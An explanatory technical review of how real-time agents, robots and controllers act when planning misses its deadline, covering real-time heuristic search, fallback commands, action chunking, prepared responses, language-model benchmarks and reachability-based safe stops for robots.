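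*Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents* (Koenig and Sun, 2009) describes LSS-LRTA*, which learns more from each search. It runs A* from the current state for a fixed number of expansions and picks the state with the lowest g + h on the frontier, the edge of the region it has searched. Before the agent moves there, the algorithm updates the estimates for all the states it has expanded.

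Suppose the robot is in a courtyard estimated to be 3 minutes from the library. The search finds that the only way out takes 2 minutes and leads to a corner estimated to be 4 minutes from the library. The courtyard's new estimate is 2 + 4 = 6 minutes, so the robot is less likely to go back there later.

The search has to stop before the deadline to leave time for the update. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, measured in advance how many states their program could expand in a given time. They based the fixed budgets on the average duration of a planning step because rare delays, probably from tasks such as memory allocation, made the maximum too large. A robot with a budget based on the average would sometimes miss its deadline.

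The designer must also decide how much of the partial path the agent should follow before it searches again. In a platform video game, Kiesel and colleagues found that LSS-LRTA* performed worse when it committed to the whole path after a short search than when it committed to one action. It did better when it followed the whole path but used all of the travel time for a larger next search. Cserna and colleagues used this larger search in their tests and found that committing to several actions was consistently better than committing to one.

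### How a partial path leads to a dead end

A frontier state can look promising even though the agent can no longer avoid failure from there. Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is at cell 0 with a speed of 3, and it has to stop before a wall that fills cell 10 and turn into a side street.

The search looks two steps ahead. If the robot accelerates to 4 and then 5, it reaches cell 9, which is free and closest to the library, so LSS-LRTA* chooses this path. However, after the first step the robot can no longer avoid a crash. At cell 4 with a speed of 4, even the hardest braking takes it 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells further, into the wall at cell 10.

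Learning may not correct this mistake in time. The algorithm assigns an infinite cost to a state with no way forward, but it may not identify that state until the robot is too close to stop.

Cserna and colleagues tested LSS-LRTA* in two simulations. The agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid full of moving obstacles in the first, and drive round racetracks in the second, where, as in the example, it could change its speed only gradually. The agent often crashed when it had little time to plan, and it still failed in some runs with 1,000 expansions per action.

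### Keeping a route to safety during the search

To avoid such dead ends, Cserna and colleagues have the designer mark some states as safe, meaning the agent can probably still reach a goal from them. On the racetrack, these are the states where the vehicle has stopped. On the grid, they are shelters that the obstacles cannot enter.

Safe RTS alternates between two searches. The first looks for a good path to the goal, as LSS-LRTA* does. The second starts from the most promising frontier state and looks for a route to a safe state, guided by an estimate of the number of steps needed. On the racetrack, that estimate is the number of steps needed to brake to a halt.

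Each search starts with a budget of ten expansions. The algorithm doubles the budget for the next round if the second search fails and resets it to ten if that search succeeds. When time runs out, the agent heads for the best frontier state but commits only to the part of the path that ends in a state with a known route to safety. If there is no such state, the agent stays where it is when it can.

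In the example, this method rejects the path to cell 9. The robot can instead keep its speed of 3 for two steps and reach cell 6. From there, it can slow to 2, 1 and 0 and stop at cell 9, just before the wall.

Safe RTS never failed in the tests when it could commit to several actions at once. A simpler variant, which only noted safe states that LSS-LRTA* happened to find, was not reliable, so the planner has to spend some of its time searching for safe states. However, Cserna and colleagues measured time in node expansions rather than seconds, which leaves out irregular delays on a real computer.

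They also prove that Safe RTS keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal, provided that the agent starts in a safe state, can remain in any safe state, and always has a route from there to the goal. In the grid tests, the agent did not always start in a safe state, and the experiments mostly used a rule for choosing actions that differed slightly from the one in the proof.

No search with limited time can be safe everywhere. At a fork where one path leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, the two can look identical for longer than the agent can search, so whichever path an algorithm chooses could be the dead end. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) later studied how Safe RTS behaves and redesigned it in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*.

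### Searching with a learned policy

In *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (Yang, Mishani and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm also starts along a partial path when time runs out. The paper's algorithm, PACHS, uses two neural networks from reinforcement learning, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates their value. Robots usually run only the actor after training. PACHS searches through the actor's proposals, using the critic's estimates as its heuristic, and examines many branches in parallel.

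In the real-time version, the arm has a limited time to plan, for example 3 s. If PACHS has not found a path to the goal by then, it picks the action with the best priority from those still waiting and traces the path that leads to it. The arm executes the first few actions on that path, observes the result and plans again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that pushes a T-shaped object into position. The arm carried out ten actions after each 3 s search and could replan up to 30 times. PACHS reached the goal more often than the actor alone, and more often than a method that ran the actor many times in parallel and kept the best attempt.

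The benefit was largest where the actor was weak. A separate test required finding a complete path, with a budget of 100,000 evaluated actions instead of a time limit. When target positions were random, a single run of the actor solved 20% of tasks, while PACHS solved 100%.

An object on a table stays still while the planner works, so these tests do not show how well PACHS would work in moving surroundings. The delivery robot would travel 4.5 m in 3 s. PACHS also has no step like the second search in Safe RTS, so a partial path could still end somewhere the robot cannot recover from.

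### Choosing a move from an interrupted tree search

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many sequences of moves. After each simulation, it updates the average value of every move in the sequence. It favours moves with high averages but also tries moves it has rarely visited. When the search is interrupted, each possible first move has an average value and a visit count.

Programs usually play the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest average. Suppose one move has won 36 of 60 simulations, an average of 0.60, and another has won 3 of 4, an average of 0.75. If we treat the simulations as independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.06 for the first move and 0.22 for the second, so the second move's lead of 0.15 may well be luck. The first move has held a good average over many more trials, which is why the search kept returning to it.

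However, visit counts lag behind changes in a move's estimated value. If the search finds a strong reply to the leading move just before the deadline, the move's average begins to fall but its visit count is still the highest. The agent may then play a move that a slightly longer search would have rejected.

Visit counts are also less useful after very few simulations. An empty 19-by-19 Go board has 362 possible first moves, including a pass, so 32 simulations leave at least 330 untried. In programs like AlphaZero, a policy network largely determines which moves get these visits. The most-visited move may therefore be the one the network rated highest before the search began, and the search may not improve on that choice.

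Gumbel MuZero, which Danihelka and colleagues presented in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022), chooses moves differently:

1. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy network gives each move and adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution. The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the network's policy, and the four highest, for example, are four different draws.
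2. It divides the simulations among these candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half. With 16 simulations and four candidates, each candidate gets two simulations, and then the best two get four more each.
3. It adds a term to each sum that rises with the move's estimated value, and plays the move with the highest total.

If the value estimates are correct, choosing a move this way can't do worse on average than drawing one from the network's policy. Without the value term, the algorithm would play the move with the highest original sum, which is equivalent to drawing from the policy. Another move can overtake that one only if its value term is larger, which means its value is at least as high. Danihelka and colleagues reported much better results than earlier methods when the search had few simulations.

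The algorithm needs the number of simulations in advance to schedule its rounds, which makes it a contract algorithm. If the deadline is uncertain, the designer has to either choose a number small enough for the search to finish in time or restart the search repeatedly, doubling the budget each time.

### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can mistake a delayed loss for one it has avoided. This is the horizon effect. Consider a chess position with these pieces, where Black is to move:

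- **White:** king on g1, rook on a1, pawns on b3 and c2.
- **Black:** king on g4, bishop on a2, pawn on h3.

The rook attacks the bishop, which has no safe square. If the bishop moves to b1, the rook takes it, and if the bishop takes the pawn on b3, the other pawn recaptures. If a bishop is worth three pawns, Black's best choice is to take on b3 and lose a net two pawns.

Suppose the program searches only one move by Black and one reply by White, then counts the material. If Black pushes the h-pawn to h2, White has to deal with the check before taking the bishop. White's king can capture the pawn, in which case Black loses one point. The program scores that above losing two points, so Black gives up the pawn.

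On the next turn, the bishop is still trapped. Black takes on b3 after all and has lost three points instead of two. The program would have found this by searching one more move for each side.

A short search can make the same mistake on the pavement. If it looks only one second ahead, it may rank a swerve that delays a collision by two seconds above braking at once, because the collision happens after the period it searches. A better estimate of the frontier states would help, though a learned estimate has errors too. Yang and colleagues say that Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations for each decision, which limits how far ahead it can look with the same amount of computing.

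### Preparing plans for every starting moment

A search can also finish too late for its plan to be used. Every plan for a changing world assumes a starting time, which may have passed by the time the search ends. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) address this in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* by planning for all starting times in advance.

Their example is a food delivery robot that has to wait for a cook to finish a meal. It can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road, but a freight train blocks the faster one from 3:20 to 3:40. The best plan depends on when the food is ready:

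| Departure | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes after departure |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Take the slow road | 20 minutes after departure |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train, then take the fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Take the fast road | 10 minutes after departure |

The robot can prepare this table while the cook is still working and look up the right plan when the food is ready. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, RePEAT, builds such tables with a series of searches. Each search finds the best plan for the earliest departure time the table does not yet cover and works out how long that plan is certain to remain the best. If something interrupts RePEAT, the agent already has optimal plans for the earliest departures.

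The researchers tested the method on three large grid maps where obstacles blocked cells at random times. They first checked whether an agent could wait until its departure to plan. On a map from a video game, planning took longer than the resulting plan stayed valid in only 0.6% of cases. This happened in 10.8% of cases on a map with random obstacles and 11.1% on a map divided into rooms. In such cases, an agent might keep replanning and never be able to leave.

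Looking up a prepared plan took roughly a microsecond or less, but preparing the plans took much longer. With under 100 s of computing, RePEAT covered the next 100 s of departures in 34.5% of cases on the video-game map, 36.1% on the random map and 80.5% on the map with rooms. With 30 minutes, these figures rose to 60.3%, 77.8% and 96.3%. The video-game map was the hardest for RePEAT, but preparation also helped least there because ordinary replanning almost always worked.

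Thomas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could keep avoidance manoeuvres ready in this way in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, but they did not test this. Their method assumes that the agent knows in advance how every obstacle will move. That is reasonable for trains on a timetable, but a delivery robot would have to predict where pedestrians will walk, and a prepared plan could fail if one of them changed direction.

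## Choosing what to send when no new action is ready

When a deadline passes and the planner has returned nothing usable, the simplest choices are to send a zero command or repeat the last one. If the agent has prepared in advance, it can instead continue a stored sequence of actions or use a response made for the situation. A reflex policy, as in Muppidi and colleagues' games, can also supply an action, but it needs a trained network that runs at every step.

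### Zero and hold in a simple example

Control engineers face the same choice when a wireless network loses a command on its way to a motor. Suppose a controller tries to keep a quantity x at zero, such as a robot's distance from the middle of the pavement. At each step, x changes to

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where u is the command. Without a command, the error grows by 20% per step. The controller sends u = −0.9x, so a command that arrives on time reduces the error to 30% of its previous value.

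The robot starts at x = 1. The first command is −0.9, which brings x to 0.3. The second command should be −0.27, which would bring x to 0.09, but it doesn't arrive:

- **Zero:** x becomes 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36.
- **Hold:** x becomes 1.2 × 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.54.

Holding the last command overshoots because −0.9 suited an error of 1 and is more than three times too strong for an error of 0.3. If the third command is missing too, sending zero leaves an error of 0.43, while holding leaves an error of −1.55, which is further from the middle than the robot was at the start.

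### Why neither choice is always better

Zero does better here partly because the controller corrects errors so strongly. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two strategies using the best gain for each. The gain is the factor that multiplies x (−0.9 in the example), and the best gain minimizes the expected sum, over all future steps, of the squared error plus a weight times the squared command. He assumed that the network loses each command independently with probability p.

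If the weight on commands is zero, sending zero is always better in systems with one variable. For the system above, starting at x = 1, the lowest possible costs are

zero: 1 / (1 − 1.44p)

hold: (1 − 1.44p²) / (1 − 1.44p)².

These come to 1.17 and 1.35 when the network loses one command in ten, and to 3.6 and 8.2 when it loses half. The best gain for zero is −1.2 at any loss rate, so the designer can set it without knowing how often commands will be lost. The best gain for hold weakens as losses increase, reaching −0.375 when half the commands are lost.

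Hold can do better when strong commands are heavily penalized, for example because they use a lot of energy. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the previous one is usually close to the right one. With a penalty weight of 10 and one command in ten lost, Schenato's equations give a cost of about 7.8 for zero and 7.4 for hold. At very high loss rates, zero is better again because hold overshoots during long gaps. Once the loss rate reaches 1/1.2², or about 69%, neither strategy can keep the expected squared error bounded.

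### A drone that has to hover

A hovering drone needs constant thrust to balance its weight. If its controller misses a deadline and the motors receive a zero-thrust command, the drone drops about 1.2 m in half a second and is then falling at 4.9 m/s. If the motors hold the last command instead, the drone stays roughly where it is.

*Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) relates the choice between sending zero and holding the last command to the controller's job. When a robot follows a planned path, the command is usually zero if the robot is exactly on the path, so sending zero amounts to assuming that no correction is needed. When a helicopter keeps its altitude in wind, the command has to counter the wind, so holding the last command amounts to assuming that the wind hasn't changed.

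Hold repeats the last command, so it works well only if that command is still suitable. If the drone was applying 20% more thrust than it needs to hover, perhaps to recover from a gust, it will keep accelerating upwards at about 2 m/s² until a new command arrives.

The designer can also change what a zero command does. If the flight hardware adds each command to a fixed hover thrust, a zero command keeps the drone hovering.

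### Surviving several missed deadlines in a row

Schenato's model treats each loss as independent, but missed deadlines often come in bursts. Maggio and colleagues, several of whom worked at Bosch, report that many industrial systems are designed around average running times plus a safety margin. A temporary overload can then make a controller miss several consecutive deadlines. They therefore ask whether a system stays stable if it never misses more than n deadlines in a row.

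The pavement example is simple enough to check by hand. Let K be the gain, and suppose that each on-time command uses a fresh measurement. If there are n misses between two on-time commands, x is multiplied over that interval by

zero: (1.2 + K) × 1.2ⁿ

hold: 1.2ⁿ⁺¹ + K(1.2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 0.2.

The error shrinks in the long run, for any order of hits and misses, if this factor stays between −1 and 1 for every possible number of misses.

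| Gain | Misses in a row tolerated with zero | Misses in a row tolerated with hold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| −0.375 | 1 | 5 |

Sending zero tolerates far more missed deadlines than repeating the last command when the gain is stronger, but the reverse is true when it is weaker. With the weaker gain, though, each on-time command removes only 17.5% of the error. A designer therefore has to choose the gain and the fallback together.

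Most machines have several interacting variables, such as position, speed and tilt, so a single factor is not enough. Maggio and colleagues use one matrix, A_H, for a step on which the controller meets its deadline and another, A_M, for a step on which it misses. In the simplest case, the possible stretches of behaviour are

A_H, A_H A_M, A_H A_M², …, A_H A_Mⁿ,

where each product represents some number of misses followed by a hit. The order of these stretches matters, since two of them can each be stable when repeated and still make the system unstable when they alternate.

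The test uses the joint spectral radius, which measures the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. The system is stable if and only if this number is below 1. No algorithm can decide whether it is in every case, so software computes an upper and a lower bound. If the upper bound is below 1, the system is stable. If the lower bound is above 1, some permitted sequence of hits and misses will destabilize it. If 1 lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive.

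This method can be too pessimistic if the designer also knows, for example, that the controller misses at most two deadlines in any hundred. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* extends the analysis to such limits. Maggio and colleagues also warn that a controller may keep the system stable through several misses in a row and still perform badly while they occur.

### What to do with the late computation

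The designer must also decide what happens to the computation that missed its deadline. Maggio and colleagues compare three options.

The system can kill the late computation and start a new one. The next command is then based on a fresh measurement, but the program may already have updated some of its internal values, and undoing those changes is risky. If the input caused the slow computation, the next input will probably be similar and may cause another missed deadline.

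The system can instead let the late computation finish during the next period and skip the one due to start then. Maggio and colleagues consider this the best way to relieve an overloaded processor, but the resulting command is based on an old measurement.

Finally, the system can let the late computation finish and queue a new one behind it. If both finish in time, it uses the newer result. However, running two computations in one period can delay other tasks on the same processor.

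### Continuing a stored sequence

A controller that plans several steps ahead can send all the planned commands at once. Schenato describes a networked version in which each packet contains the current command and predicted future ones, and the motor uses the next prediction if a packet goes missing. This takes more computing and bandwidth than applying zero or repeating the last command.

In the pavement example, the first packet would contain −0.9 and then −0.27, since the controller can predict that x will be 0.3. If the second packet is lost, the stored command brings x to 0.09, the same value a new command would have produced.

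But the prediction can be wrong. Suppose someone bumps into the robot after the first step, so that x is −0.3 instead of 0.3. The stored command now pushes the robot further from the middle, to −0.63. Sending zero would have moved it to −0.36, and holding would have moved it to −1.26.

Many learned robot policies produce a chunk of actions at a time. Suppose a robot arm needs a new action every 20 ms, and its policy takes 100 ms to compute a chunk of 50 actions. If the arm finishes one chunk before the policy starts on the next, it has to pause for 100 ms. If the policy starts early and the arm switches as soon as the new chunk is ready, the two chunks may follow different paths. The old chunk might take the arm to the left of a cup and the new one to the right, so the arm jerks when it switches.

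Real-time chunking, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is designed to prevent this (Black, Galliker and Levine, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2025). The policy computes the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. In the example, the arm will perform five more actions from the current chunk before the new one is ready, so the algorithm fixes those five as the start of the new chunk. The policy then generates the rest to follow smoothly from them, much as an image generator can fill in a missing part of a picture.

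The old actions after those five also guide the new chunk, but the later ones have less influence. The arm can therefore respond to new camera images without abruptly changing course. The method works, without retraining, on policies that build a chunk gradually out of random noise.

The rest of the old chunk also serves as a fallback. If the policy starts computing when 25 actions remain, the arm has half a second of movement left, and the new chunk can arrive 0.4 s later than expected before the arm runs out of actions. The designer still has to decide what the arm does if it runs out. Some planners end every stored plan with a stop verified in advance.

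### Preparing responses for emergencies

A stored sequence relies on events going roughly as predicted. An agent can also prepare different responses for different events and choose among them when one occurs.

Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning*, describe this approach for CIRCA, a control architecture that separates planning from the system that carries plans out. The system watches for states that its current plan does not cover. When it detects one, it estimates the shortest time in which a failure could occur, such as an aircraft crash, and picks a response accordingly:

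| Time before a possible failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Very short | Switch to a plan in a small, fast cache, within a guaranteed time |
| Long enough to load a plan but perhaps not to make one | Load a plan from a larger store and carry it out |
| Very long, or no failure in prospect | Make a new plan, using an anytime method that stops before the failure could occur |

The cache only needs to hold plans for the most urgent emergencies, since there is time to load or compute the others. A state that no stored plan covers is safe only if the planner has time to deal with it before failure. Atkins and Durfee were testing the method on a simulated aircraft when they published, but gave no results. The method's safety depends on the estimate of the time until failure, because overestimating it could lead the system to start planning when it should already be acting.

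### Prepared responses for agents that use a screen

When an agent operates a computer, a dialog box can close before the agent responds. The agent usually takes a screenshot, sends it to a language model that can process images, and performs the action the model returns. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 567 ms for one such loop in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*. They reduced the delay by having the model prepare a policy tree while nothing was happening on the screen.

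Despite its name, the tree is a flat list of branches. Each branch describes something that might appear on the screen and specifies an action, a deadline for that action and a level of confidence. The tree must remain valid for long enough to cover the next slow planning call:

T ≥ L + M,

where T is how long the tree stays valid, L is a planning time that 95% of calls stay within, and M is a safety margin of 0.5 s. In their main setup, L + M came to about 2.4 s.

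When the screen changes, the same model only has to name the matching branch, which takes about 325 ms, and ordinary code then performs the prepared action. The system takes no action and plans again if no branch matches, if the match is ambiguous, or if the branch has expired. It also rejects branches whose confidence is too low. Taking no action is reasonable for a dialog box that can safely close by itself, but a drone would still need something to keep it in the air.

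Dong and colleagues tested the method with a prompt that asked for one of three keys and then disappeared. The agent didn't know in advance which key it would be. With 650 ms to respond, prepared trees succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary loop in 21. With 500 ms, prepared trees succeeded in 28 and the ordinary loop in none. An agent that prepared a fixed sequence without looking at the prompt never succeeded, and neither did one that predicted two steps ahead but called the full model again before acting.

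The system recorded no incorrect keypresses in the main test, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In three of the nine failures at 650 ms, the system chose the wrong branch, but its keypress apparently wasn't counted as incorrect because it arrived after the prompt had closed. On an ordinary computer, a late keypress could go to whatever window is open by then. In another test, with five possible keys, wrong keypresses counted against the system when the tree had too few branches.

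Prepared trees also need a model that can recognize the right branch quickly. With one model that took about 2.5 s to recognize a branch, prepared trees failed in all 43 trials, while the ordinary loop succeeded in 22. On 39 tasks from another benchmark, prepared trees completed 6 and the ordinary loop completed 7. The trees did better when the agent could know the response in advance, and worse when it had to perform several steps or use a value or position that appeared only later.

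### How benchmarks treat a late answer

Researchers who test language models in real time also have to decide what happens when an answer is late. Their choice affects the model's score and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of the games Frogger and Snake that advance after a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a null action. In Frogger, this leaves the frog where it is while the cars keep moving, which can be fatal.

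They trained a language model with four billion parameters for these conditions in three ways:

1. It learned by reinforcement learning in games that kept moving while it reasoned.
2. It received each new game state as soon as it appeared, even in the middle of its reasoning.
3. It started with 1,600 tokens per game step, and the interval shrank every 40 training steps until it reached the target. For a target of 50 tokens, each reduction was about 20%.

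The researchers then compared it with three agents built on the same model. One had learned in games that paused until it answered. Another had to answer within the token limit, so it never missed a deadline. The third, AgileThinker, ran one process that kept reasoning and a second that used the unfinished reasoning to choose actions quickly. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50.

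| Agent | Loss on the kinds of task used in training | Loss on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with all three methods | 18% | 31% |
| Forced to answer within the limit | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in games that waited | At least 97% | At least 97% |

An agent that acted without reasoning was unaffected by the interval but earned little reward overall.

Forcing an answer changed how the agent failed. On a new Frogger task with 50 tokens per step, the agent trained in games that paused until it moved lost every game by failing to act in time. The agent with the forced answer never lost that way, but it lost 75.8% of games through bad moves. The agent trained with all three methods lost 19.0% by inaction and 11.7% through bad moves, and won the rest. With 400 tokens per step, the agent with the forced answer did slightly better than the agent trained with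 all three methods, winning 97.2% of games compared with 94.6%.

Schneider and colleagues note that their gradual training requires control over the speed of the environment, which a designer doesn't have in the physical world. They tested only one small model in simple games, and measured time in tokens instead of seconds.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats late answers differently, by carrying them out when they arrive. Its 50 web tasks and games include bidding in an auction and steering a snake. If a model takes four seconds to choose a click, the environment advances four seconds and then receives the click. The benchmark substitutes a wait only if the model finishes without producing a valid action. A late answer can therefore do harm, for example by steering the snake into a wall that it reached while the model was choosing.

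Waiting can also do harm. In a driving game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead, chose to wait for one second and crashed. The same wait on an auction page would only have used up some of the bidding time.

Tang and colleagues measured the overall effect of delay by comparing this setup with one that paused while the model was thinking. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with pauses and 14% without them. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. The drops reflect both late actions and missed observations, because the models also skipped any screen images that appeared while they were thinking.

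The benchmark applies a valid late action even if the situation has changed completely. Tang and colleagues suggest that future systems should decide when to discard or revise such actions, and cite the work on real-time chunking. In the pavement example, if the first command of −0.9 arrives one step late, x has already grown from 1 to 1.2. Applying the command brings x to 0.54, discarding it lets x grow to 1.44, and revising it to −1.08 to suit the new position brings x to 0.36.

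## Keeping a checked stop inside every plan

A stored plan works as a fallback only until its last step. A planner can remove that limit by accepting only plans that end in a stop it has already checked for collisions. If the next plan is late, the robot finishes the current one and comes to rest. This gives the robot persistent feasibility, which means that a new safe plan or a safe stop is always available before the current plan ends. Because the stop is part of the plan, this method doesn't need a separate backup controller.

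### Why a collision-free plan is not enough

As in the earlier example of the robot driving towards a wall, a plan can avoid every obstacle and still leave the robot in an inevitable collision state, from which it will hit something whatever it does.

The same problem can affect any planner that joins short plans end to end. If one plan ends with the robot moving towards a nearby obstacle, there may be no feasible next plan. *Receding Fixed-Horizon Optimization for Near-Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control* (2025) describes this problem and adds a safety term to the optimisation to make such endings less likely. Requiring a checked stop in every plan rules them out, because a stopped robot cannot hit a stationary obstacle.

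### The proof by induction

The proof shows that the robot is safe at the start and that each planning cycle keeps it safe:

1. At the start, the robot has a safe plan that ends in a stop. Standing still is enough.
2. While the robot carries out the first part of this plan, the planner looks for another one that begins at the next deadline and also ends in a checked stop.
3. If the planner finds one in time, the robot switches to it. Otherwise, the robot completes the old stop and waits there until the planner finds a new plan.

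Either way, the robot is following a plan with a checked stop, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle.

The proof holds even if the planner is slow. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) proves no limit on the planner's running time and cuts the planner off at the deadline. If the planner missed every deadline, a robot that began at rest would never move. By contrast, the controllers that Maggio and colleagues studied can become unstable after too many missed deadlines in a row.

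### How much ground the robot must check

At full speed, the delivery robot travels 0.75 m per planning cycle and needs 0.30 m to stop under ideal braking, so each new full-speed plan needs at least 1.05 m of clear pavement. The planner starts work one cycle earlier, when the robot is 0.75 m further back, so the sensors have to cover at least 1.80 m.

Suppose the suitcase is 1.75 m ahead when a cycle begins. The next plan will start 0.75 m further on, where the suitcase will be 1 m away. The planner rejects any plan to continue straight ahead at full speed, because that needs 1.05 m. If the planner finds no way round, the robot brakes at the next deadline and stops 0.7 m short of the suitcase.

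Real robots need more room to stop than ideal braking would take. Kousik and colleagues' Segway robot took up to 0.625 m to stop from 1.25 m/s, about three times the 0.21 m that constant braking at 3.75 m/s² would take. If the delivery robot also needed three times its ideal braking distance, each plan would have to cover 1.65 m and the sensors would have to cover 2.40 m.

Kousik and colleagues give a general formula for the sensor range:

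D ≥ (T + τ)v + 2ε,

where T is the duration of a plan, τ is the planning time, v is the robot's top speed, and ε is the largest error in its estimated position. For the Segway, this comes to (1 + 0.5) × 1.25 + 2 × 0.14 = 2.16 m. Its laser scanner was accurate up to 4 m.

### What the guarantee assumes

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The robot starts with a safe plan | It has no checked stop to use in the first cycle |
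| Obstacles stay still or within predicted limits | Someone steps into the space the robot needs to stop |
| The sensors detect every obstacle within the required range | The robot detects an obstacle when it is already too close to stop |
| The robot stays within a known distance of its planned path | It clips an obstacle beside the path |
| The brakes work as modelled | The stop takes more room than the planner checked |
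| The stop begins on time | The robot drives beyond the last point from which it can stop safely |

Kousik and colleagues treat hidden areas as obstacles, which works if nothing can come out of them. A pavement robot would also have to allow for a child running out from behind a parked van.

If wet leaves halve the delivery robot's braking force, it needs 0.60 m to stop instead of 0.30 m and may hit something just beyond the ground it checked. A designer can allow for this by checking each stop with the weakest braking the robot is likely to have. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) takes a related approach to failures of thrusters and other actuators. For each type of failure in its model, it computes the states from which the robot could still reach the next point on its path.

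The designer must keep a slow planner from delaying the code that starts the stop. On the Segway, locating the robot and updating its map took 0.2 s of each 0.5 s cycle, so Kousik and colleagues cut off the optimiser after 0.3 s.

### Reachability-based Trajectory Design

Kousik and colleagues' method, Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD), does most of the computing before the robot starts moving.

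For the Segway, each plan k is a turning rate and a speed, which together define an arc. The researchers simulated a more detailed model of the robot following these arcs and bounded how far it strayed from them. They then computed a forward reachable set, which contains every point that any part of the robot could touch while following each arc, allowing for this tracking error.

The computation represents the set with a polynomial w(x, k), whose value is at least 1 at every point x that the robot could touch with plan k. It may also be at least 1 at some points the robot cannot reach. The robot then avoids more space than necessary, but the check remains safe.

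In each cycle, the robot does the following:

1. It predicts where it will be at the next deadline.
2. It detects the obstacles around it, enlarges them to allow for position errors, and represents their edges as a finite set of points.
3. It looks for the plan with the lowest cost, for example the one that ends closest to the next waypoint, among those with w(p, k) < 1 at every obstacle point p.
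4. If the optimiser finds no such plan in time, the robot brakes along the old arc.

Checking separate points is safe only if the robot cannot intrude too far between them. For a round robot of radius R, a gap of 2√(2Rb − b²) between points lets it intrude by at most b. The Segway has a radius of 0.38 m, so with b = 5 cm the points along a straight edge can be about 37 cm apart. The planner enlarges each obstacle by b, so the robot can't reach the real obstacle through such a gap.

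The arcs do not include a braking phase, so the researchers make each plan long enough for the robot to stop within the area checked for the arc. On the real Segway, a one-second plan at 1.25 m/s covers 1.25 m. The robot travels half of that during the planning cycle and has 0.625 m left, which equals the longest stopping distance they measured. They did not prove that braking always stays within the checked area, so this part of the guarantee depends on tests.

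### RTD in simulation and on hardware

Kousik and colleagues compared RTD with two other planners. One used a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which builds a plan from randomly chosen manoeuvres. The other used nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC), which optimises a sequence of commands using a detailed model of the robot.

They ran 1,000 random trials with each of two simulated robots. The Segway crossed a room containing 6 to 15 boxes, and a small car-like Rover drove along a two-lane road with three obstacles. The table shows the results when each robot had 0.5 s to plan in each cycle and a limited sensor range.

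| Robot | Planner | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | RTD | 96.3% | 0% |
| Segway | RRT | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| Segway | NMPC | 0% | 0% |
| Rover | RTD | 95.4% | 0% |
| Rover | RRT | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Rover | NMPC | 0% | 0% |

RTD had a clear advantage in the cluttered room. On the road, RRT reached the goal slightly more often than RTD and crashed once. The researchers had tuned RRT to the road's layout, which was harder to do for randomly placed boxes.

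NMPC never reached the goal because it computed too slowly near obstacles. When it had ten seconds to plan each half-second of movement and could detect all the obstacles, it reached the goal in 97.0% of Segway trials and 99.6% of Rover trials. A faster solver might therefore have done much better within the time limit.

RRT also tried to include a braking manoeuvre in its plans. In one Segway trial, the planner could not find a new plan while the robot was passing between obstacles, so the robot tried to brake along its previous path. It did not follow that path exactly and touched an obstacle. A planned stop is therefore safe only if the planner also allows for tracking error.

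RRT's crash rate on the Segway was 2.4% under the time limit. It is unclear whether this is an increase or a decrease, because the paper lists the rate with ten seconds of planning as 1.4% in one table and 3.6% in another.

Larger safety margins can also prevent crashes. With the Segway's obstacles enlarged by 0.65 m, slightly more than its stopping distance, neither RRT nor NMPC crashed. However, even with ten seconds to plan, RRT reached the goal in only 71.9% of trials and NMPC in only 83.5%, because the margins closed off many gaps.

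RTD still had no crashes when the researchers reduced the sensor range to roughly the minimum given by their formula. It reached the goal in 96.2% of Segway trials and 95.2% of Rover trials, almost as often as with the longer range.

In hardware tests, the Segway drove at up to 1.25 m/s among randomly placed 30 cm cubes, and the Rover drove at 1 to 1.5 m/s on a seven-metre mock road. The Rover completed 26 trials without a crash, but that is a small sample. A robot that crashed in one trial in ten would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

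### Robot arms

A robot arm can use the same method, but its reachable set is harder to compute because every joint affects where the rest of the arm goes. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) computes sets for each joint in advance and combines them while the arm is working. In each plan, every joint accelerates at a constant rate during the planning period and then slows to a stop. If the optimiser runs out of time, the arm continues with the previous plan and comes to rest.

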